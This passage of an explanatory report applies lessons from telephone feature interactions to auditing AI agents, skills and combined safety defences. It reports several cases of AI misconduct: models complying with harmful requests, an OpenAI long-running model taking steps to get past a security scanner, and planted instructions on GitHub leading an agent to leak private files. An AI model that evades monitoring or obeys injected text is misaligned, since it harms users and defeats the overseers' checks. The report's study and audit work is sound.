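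They turned these reasons into a quick test that predicts whether two defences will work together. On 30 previously untried combinations, its balanced accuracy was 86 percent, the average of its success rates on the combinations that worked and those that did not. A simpler rule, which accepted two defences only if they acted at different stages of a model's development, scored 36 percent. The test has the same purpose as Kolberg and Magill's filter for telephone features.

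### Changes to language models

Language models also show conflicts of this kind. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of methods for changing a trained model, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The methods corrected facts, removed hazardous knowledge or compressed the model so that it needed less computing power. Compression often undid the corrections or made knowledge harder to remove.

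The order of the changes mattered, as it did for boxes in a Distributed Feature Composition chain. Corrections generally survived better if the developer first compressed the model by removing some of its connections. When the developer instead compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, the better order depended on the compression method. A general knowledge test was a poor measure of how well two changes worked together, so a developer who relied on it could miss the damage.

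A single defence can also affect risks it was never meant to address. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 language models with a defence against harmful content, bias or loss of privacy, and measured how each defence changed the other kinds of risk. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1 percent) showed a statistically significant change. The other risk became worse in 83 of these and better in 45.

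These are interactions between a defence and the rest of the model's behaviour, so they are more like a feature that changes the basic call than a clash between two features. A change counted as "significant" if it was large compared with the variation across five repeated runs, and some of these changes were small. About eight of the 166 comparisons would pass this threshold by chance even if the defences had no effect.

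Some of the damage appeared only in more demanding tests. After a procedure that removed harmful knowledge, one model was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information. But when the researchers tried to extract email addresses from its training data, the leakage rate was 60 percent higher than in the original model.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether any additional training would have had the same effect. In four cases where a defence had made another risk worse, they instead gave the original model a similar amount of training on mathematics problems. That risk rose less than it had with the defence in two cases and fell in the other two. This is good evidence that the defences caused part of the damage in those cases, although the researchers chose the four because the risk had increased.

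### Safe alone, unsafe together

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Two tools can create a risk together even if each works perfectly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, including Kästner and Kang, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary calendar agent that has one tool for listing events, another for changing them and a third for sending email.

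A user books a private medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting. The user's AI agent reads the calendar, moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain the change, mentioning the appointment. Each tool has done what its developer intended, and no attacker is involved. In Zave's email example, an automatic reply revealed a correspondent's identity in much the same way.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases mathematically. Let A be the set of capabilities that a system starts with. A list of rules states which capabilities together produce another. The closure of A, written cl(A), contains everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

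cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The symbol ∩ means the members that both sets share, and ∅ is the empty set, so the formula means that the system can never reach anything forbidden.

Spera's theorem states that combining two safe sets of abilities can produce an unsafe one. A small example proves it. Suppose the ability to read private records and the ability to send messages together produce the forbidden ability to disclose private records, and this is the only rule. Either ability is then safe by itself, but a set containing both allows disclosure.

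- cl({r}) = {r}, so a system that can only read the records is safe.
- cl({s}) = {s}, so a system that can only send messages is safe.
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}, so a system that can do both is unsafe.

Spera acknowledges that the example is simple and that mathematicians and security researchers already knew of the effect. The theorem shows that checking parts separately cannot guarantee that every combination is safe, but not how often a combination will be unsafe.

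Checking pairs is not enough either, because a rule may require three capabilities at once. A program can quickly check a whole set of capabilities by applying the rules, but only if somebody has written all the relevant rules.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so in this model a new part can add risk but never remove it. The model suits tools and permissions better than telephone features or defences, which can also disable one another. It cannot represent that effect because its capabilities only accumulate.

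Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use to see whether real tasks involve such joint requirements. In 42.6 percent of the sequences, at least one step needed several capabilities together. The theorem's basic condition is therefore common, but most of these steps could be harmless, so we can infer little from the figure about how often dangerous combinations occur.

### How many pairs of agent skills are risky?

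Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure that frequency among agent skills. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. A user may install skills from several authors, and the agent can use all of them in one session.

The researchers built a measurement system called SkillReact and applied it to 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using passwords. It then looked for ten forbidden combinations. For example, reading files and sending data could together let private information leave a computer.

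Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination by themselves, and the researchers set these aside. They called the other 651 individually safe, which meant only that the program found none of the ten combinations in them. The 651 skills form 211,575 pairs.

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 47,075 pairs, or 22.25% of all pairs | Pairs whose combined capabilities match at least one forbidden combination |
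| 78,878 hits | Matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, where one pair may have several |
| 18.2% of hits, or about 14,400 | Estimated hits that are real risks, based on a review of 200 |
| 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600 | Estimated pairs with a real risk, if the hits on the same pair are all real or all false |

The 18.2 percent is a share of hits, not of pairs. Multiplying it by 22.25 percent gives the estimate that 4.05 percent of pairs are dangerous. The true share would be higher if the real hits were spread more evenly over the flagged pairs, up to 6.78 percent if each belonged to a different pair. It could also be lower, because several real hits may belong to the same pair.

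Most hits were false alarms. The program searched for words and patterns, so it could flag a skill as using access keys when the text said it needed none. In other cases, both capabilities were real, but the reviewer saw no plausible way for them to cause the harm.

The estimate of 18.2 percent is rather uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.3 to 27.4 percent. The combination of reading files and sending data accounted for 43 percent of all hits, but the reviewers' sample included only 20 of those hits, and two were real. A third real case would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points.

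The review process may also have affected the result. Two language models judged each hit first, and one human reviewer saw their answers before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the reviewer accepted their shared judgement each time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the answers could have influenced the reviewer, and they did not test whether a second person would agree.

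Even the hits that the reviewer accepted were only plausible risks, with no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The same is true of the telephone examples that analysts constructed from feature descriptions. The results support the claim that checking skills one at a time misses some risky combinations, at least when an agent can use all its skills together. A system that keeps skills separate could prevent many of those combinations from operating.

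### Would a model use the risky combination?

A telephone switch runs a feature whenever the feature's conditions are met, but a language model may refuse to use a capability it has. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether models available in the first half of 2026 would attempt a harmful series of actions. They recorded attempts but did not check whether the actions would have succeeded.

In one test, three of Anthropic's models received the same explicit harmful request with three risky pairs of skills. Each model had nine trials. Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole request every time, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 attempted only the first part in eight trials and refused in one. Six models from other developers each agreed to the whole request at least once in nine trials, and at least one of them agreed every time.

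These differences could not show whether the skills had made the models more willing to act, so the researchers repeated the request to the six other models while varying which skills were installed. They ran 18 trials for each arrangement.

| Installed skills | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
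| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Models complied most often with no skills installed, and no more often with the risky pair than with the unrelated pair. In this control, whether a model acted depended on its disposition and the explicit request, and the particular combination of skills had no visible effect. Compliance may have been lower with skills because the additional text distracted the models or made them more cautious, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

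The control does not show whether a risky pair could make a harmful action possible. The six models had no tools and only wrote replies, so installing a skill could not give them a new ability. Anthropic's models had tools, but these included a general tool for running commands, regardless of which skills the researchers supplied. The trials also began with an explicit harmful request, so they could not reveal accidents like the one with the calendar agent.

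In a separate set of 81 trials with simplified skill descriptions, Anthropic's models attempted a forbidden action 17 times. None of these attempts occurred in the 27 trials where the researchers hid the harmful instruction in other material. A risky combination may therefore go unused with one model or prompt but become dangerous with another. Telephone engineers had to repeat their checks when somebody added a feature, and people who test agents may also have to repeat theirs when somebody replaces the model.

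### Useful skills and the model's caution

A skill with no harmful instructions can also make a model more likely to act on a harmful request. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models on three benchmarks, which covered online services, computer use and household tasks.

Each model ran with and without relevant skills, on both harmless and harmful requests. With skills, average accuracy on the harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points, from 53.7 to 64.0 percent. On the harmful requests, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points, from 43.1 to 53.4 percent. The two increases are equal by coincidence, since they come from different requests. The unsafe share rose for every model on every benchmark.

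In one example, a user asks a household agent to microwave a phone. Without skills, the agent recognises the danger and refuses. With ordinary instructions for household tasks, it still recognises the danger but puts the phone in the microwave and switches it on.

The researchers also compared individual runs on 316 harmful requests. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. Of the 165 that were unsafe without skills, only 11 became safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent took an unsafe action but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

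Skills raised the unsafe share to 53.4 percent only when they matched the task. With randomly chosen skills it was 43.4 percent, almost the same as with none. When the researchers replaced the skills with unrelated text of the same length, it averaged 39.1 percent, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. In further tests on one model, removing the step-by-step procedures reduced unsafe actions on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the procedures helped the model do things it would otherwise have refused or failed to do.

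Improving the skills made the problem worse. Over 100 rounds of revision on two of the benchmarks, the researchers kept changes that helped with harmless tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points, but the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe actions also rose, by 4.9 points. A developer who measured only the harmless tasks would have seen steady progress and missed the increase in unsafe actions.

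Zhang and colleagues tested how skills affect a model's caution, which developers instil partly through written principles. An agent could receive three skills at once, but the study never compared each skill alone with the combination, so it did not test how skills affect each other. Its results are evidence that a useful addition can weaken the safety of the system it is added to, as call waiting weakened the rule that a busy line gives a busy tone. The models were fairly small, so the size of the increase may differ for the strongest models of late 2026.

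Differences in study design may explain why these results differ from the SkillReact control, where models complied less often with skills installed. The SkillReact researchers chose skills for their capabilities, while Zhang and colleagues chose skills whose instructions matched the task. The SkillReact control also used a single explicit request that nearly every model accepted without skills, so skills could hardly increase compliance. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of requests, many of which the models had at first handled safely.

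## What does the telephone experience imply for auditing AI systems?

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system is safe to use, and is usually done by someone other than its builder. The telephone experience suggests six practices for auditing a system with many parts. Evidence from AI systems now supports some of them too, though most of it comes from one or two studies.

### Examine the installed set

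Call waiting and call forwarding clash only when they are on the same line, so an auditor should examine the parts that a customer runs together. For an AI agent, these include the model and its skills. In the SkillReact tests, with the same skills installed, one model attempted all of a harmful request every time and another refused every time.

Wang and colleagues propose a program that checks all the installed skills whenever a user adds one. It pools the skills' capabilities and looks for forbidden combinations that the new skill completes. The program blocks the installation if a combination is critical and warns if it is less serious. Each check takes less than a millisecond.

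Suppose one skill can only send data over the network, another can only write files and a third can only start programs. The last two together match a combination called "persistent backdoor", which triggers a warning. All three together match "dropper", the ability to download a file, save it and run it, which the program blocks. Checking only pairs would find a problem but understate it. The same is true for the rest of the list, because every forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden pair.

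A check on the whole set is of limited use because it soon raises an alarm for almost everyone. In the SkillReact sample, 22.25 percent of pairs matched a forbidden combination. Four skills form six pairs, so a random set of four would contain more than one flagged pair on average.

An auditor may also be unable to see all of a system's components. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which businesses build their own agents without being able to inspect the model. The platform's owner cannot anticipate every use.

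### Repeat the audit after every addition

A user with 40 skills who installs another creates 40 new pairs. An automatic check can cover them all at once, but the program that Wang and colleagues propose reports a combination, such as reading files and sending data, only if it was not already present in the set. A user who has accepted a warning about that combination will get no second warning when a more dangerous pair of skills creates it again. The program has another mode that lists every new pair, and an auditor would need that list as well.

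Having people review the whole set each time a part is added would take a lot of work. Reviewing only the pairs that include the new part would take less work, but it assumes that the new part doesn't change how the old parts interact. On Cisco's telephone switch, adding distinctive ringing reversed the order of two other features, so a review of only the new pairs could have missed the change.

Some failures appear only in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and restored limited access. An audit before release is therefore only a starting point, even if nobody adds a component later.

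### Filter cheaply, then use human judgement

Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter left engineers with fewer than 10 percent of the arrangements to study in detail, while the SkillReact filter leaves a larger share. The following illustration applies the SkillReact filter's rates to a company whose agent has 40 skills.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of skills | 40 × 39 ÷ 2 | 780 |
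| Flagged pairs | 780 × 22.25% | about 174 |
| Pairs with a real risk | 780 × 4.05% | about 32 |
| False alarms | 174 − 32 | about 142 |

These numbers are not a forecast for any particular company. They assume that:

- the 40 skills resemble a random sample of the 651 that passed the individual check;
- the agent can use all of them in one session;
- the study's single human reviewer judged correctly;
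- the hits on any one pair are either all real or all false.

Without the last assumption, the number of risky pairs could be as high as 53 at the same estimated rate of real hits. The reviewed sample is small, which alone gives a range of about 20 to 48. The risks counted as "real" are also only plausible ones. Companies choose skills for related jobs, not at random, which could raise or lower the figures.

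At ten minutes per pair, a person would need 29 hours to review the 174 pairs the filter flagged, compared with 130 hours for all 780. But about four in five of the filter's alarms are false, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing them. Publishing the false-alarm rate would let a customer judge how much human work a tool still requires. The scores in the second telephone contest did not include that rate.

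A single rate can hide large differences between combinations. Wang and colleagues found that 9 of 20 hits were real for the combination of reading a computer's settings and starting programs, but only 1 of 20 for accepting incoming connections and starting programs. An auditor with little time could begin with the first combination, although samples of 20 are too small to rank the two reliably.

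Language models might do some of the reviewing. Both models in the study rejected the same 143 of the 200 hits, and the human reviewer agreed every time. If that agreement were reliable, a person would need to examine only the other 57. But the reviewer had seen the models' answers first, so Wang and colleagues recommend a second reviewer and a round in which people decide before seeing those answers.

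A false-alarm rate also does not measure missed risks. The 200 hits all came from flagged pairs, so the study cannot show how many real risks remain among the 164,500 pairs that the filter did not flag. An auditor could also review a random sample of those pairs and publish the result.

### State what each part must keep doing

Under the formal definition, each telephone feature had a property it was supposed to satisfy, and an interaction occurred when combining features broke one of those properties. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* suggests using such properties as tests. Its example is two plugins, or add-ons, for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the last two characters of the weather code, so the forecast never appears.

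The weather plugin could come with a test that must pass whatever other plugins are installed. The test would fail when somebody switched on the smiley plugin. For a trained model, the test could be a set of examples on which the model's accuracy must stay high. For instance, a self-driving car's traffic-light detector should still recognise obvious traffic lights after engineers add a filter against deliberately altered images.

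Somebody has to choose the properties. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis used in aviation that looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. For their calendar agent, it works as follows:

1. List the people affected, here the user and the others invited to a meeting.
2. List what they value. The user wants privacy, and the others want to hear about changes promptly.
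3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as an email that gives a medical appointment as the reason for a change.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements.

The researchers then turn the requirements into exact rules. No email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient, unless the user explicitly permits it. After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

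They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps in a model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This shows that the rules can work together in a small model, but the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce them in a running agent.

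Hazard analysis covers only losses that somebody thinks of, a limit it shares with the telephone engineers' lists of properties. Doshi and colleagues also confine their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Restrict how parts can affect one another

An auditor has fewer combinations to examine if the design prevents most parts from affecting one another. Android, for example, largely stops apps from reading each other's files and makes them communicate through channels it controls. Distributed Feature Composition restricted its boxes in a similar way.

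*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for doing this in AI agents. It identifies five boundaries, which separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. At the tool boundary, for instance, text that a tool returns should count as data and never as an instruction. Many proposals also apply least privilege, which means giving each part only the access it needs. For example, a skill without network access cannot send a file anywhere, whatever the model outputs.

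Doshi and colleagues would sort possible sequences of tool use into four groups: those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those the user must confirm. These rules can also interact. One cautious rule they mention would forbid the calendar agent from sending email after listing events, while another requires an email after every change. An agent that must list events before moving a meeting could not obey both, so an auditor should also check the safety rules together.

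The restrictions also depend on accurate labels. A rule that keeps private data out of email works only if the data is labeled as private. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but an open market would need a way to certify them. Asking the user to confirm doubtful cases helps only if the questions are rare, because people stop reading them when there are too many.

Complete isolation would also remove useful interactions, like the one that let patients return a physician's call without learning his home number. It is unclear how much partial isolation reduces risk. Wang and colleagues recommend isolating skills from one another but did not test this, and AT&T never compared its box design with an alternative.

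### Check actions as they happen

A run-time check on an AI agent resembles a telephone feature manager. Zhang and colleagues tested such a check on agents with benign skills. Before each tool call, a separate checker examined the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed action, then either allowed the action or blocked it and ended the run.

They reported results for one model, Qwen3-30B, on three benchmarks. All the figures in the table are for agents with skills.

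| Benchmark | Harmful requests with an unsafe action, no guard | With guard | Accuracy on harmless tasks, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Online services | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Computer use | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The guard reduced the share of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. Adding skills raised the unsafe share by 7.9 to 15.4 points without the guard, depending on the benchmark, but by only zero to 5.3 points with it.

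This is the strongest result on AI agents for any of the six practices, but the guard still let through an unsafe action in 44 percent of the harmful household requests. On the computer-use benchmark, agents completed the harmful task in only 3.1 percent of runs but took some unsafe action in 20 percent. The guard often stopped the plan only after part of the damage was done.

Jing and colleagues point out that some plans are hard to stop because every step looks harmless. OpenAI met a related problem when its long-running model took a series of steps to get past a security scanner. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company's new monitoring follows the direction of a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session if the model seems to be evading a restriction.

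### Where the comparison with telephones is weakest

Learned parts lack specifications, but *Feature Interactions on Steroids* argues that even partial specifications are useful. For example, a developer who cannot define a correct caption can still require every caption to be short. Accuracy tests are a weaker substitute, because an average can hide damage to particular cases.

**A language model chooses how the parts combine.** A telephone switch combines features by a written rule, while an agent's model decides which tool to use next and what information to pass to it. An auditor therefore can't list every sequence of tool uses in advance. The best response is to enforce limits outside the model, as Doshi and colleagues propose, so that they block a forbidden sequence even if the model chooses it. These limits will also block some harmless sequences, and they won't prevent dangers the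 rules don't cover.

**Outputs vary between runs.** If a combination leads to an unsafe action in 5 percent of runs, nine trials will all look safe about 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹). An auditor would need 59 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. The company with 40 skills would need about 46,000 runs to test every pair this way on a single request, or about 10,300 to test only the flagged pairs. Repeating tests is workable for a filtered list, provided that auditors report a failure rate instead of a pass. It is less useful for very rare failures.

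**Attackers look for bad combinations.** Telephone customers mostly met interactions by accident, so it made sense to ask how common they were, but an attacker needs only one that works. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub where planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. An attacker could also write a skill's description to avoid the words a filter searches for. Fixed limits on access are a better defence against attackers than a low average rate of risky pairs, but they have to cover the route the attacker finds.

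**A wrong action may do more harm than a dropped call.** A caller who is cut off can usually try again, but nobody may be able to restore a file that an agent has deleted. Checking an action before it happens partly answers this objection, but stopping halfway can also do harm. If a guard stopped the calendar agent after it had moved a meeting but before it had sent the emails, people would turn up at the wrong time. Doshi and colleagues accept that when the stakes are highest, the right decision may be not to use an agent.

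### What outside evaluators examined in 2026

At the end of 2025, published evaluations mostly concerned models. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 widely used agents and found documented outside testing for only three. Four had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself, not just its underlying model. The review relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some companies may have done tests they did not publish.

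Working for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured what public models could do in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself.

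Some evaluators have begun to examine those surroundings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents that AI companies used internally could start running without human knowledge or permission, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed given the companies' safeguards. The last question is about the whole system, because the answer could change if a company altered its monitoring but kept the same model.

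In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects, in which six people will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will look for attempts to undermine safety controls and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts.

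Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of its models, starting in early December 2026. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the report.

Outside evaluations in 2026 therefore sometimes cover a model alone and sometimes a model with its developer's safeguards. Each assembled system in these projects belongs to a single company, which can give an evaluator access to most of the parts, much as Lucent could when it checked the PathStar software. None of these projects set out to examine the kind of system a customer creates by installing 40 skills from different authors.
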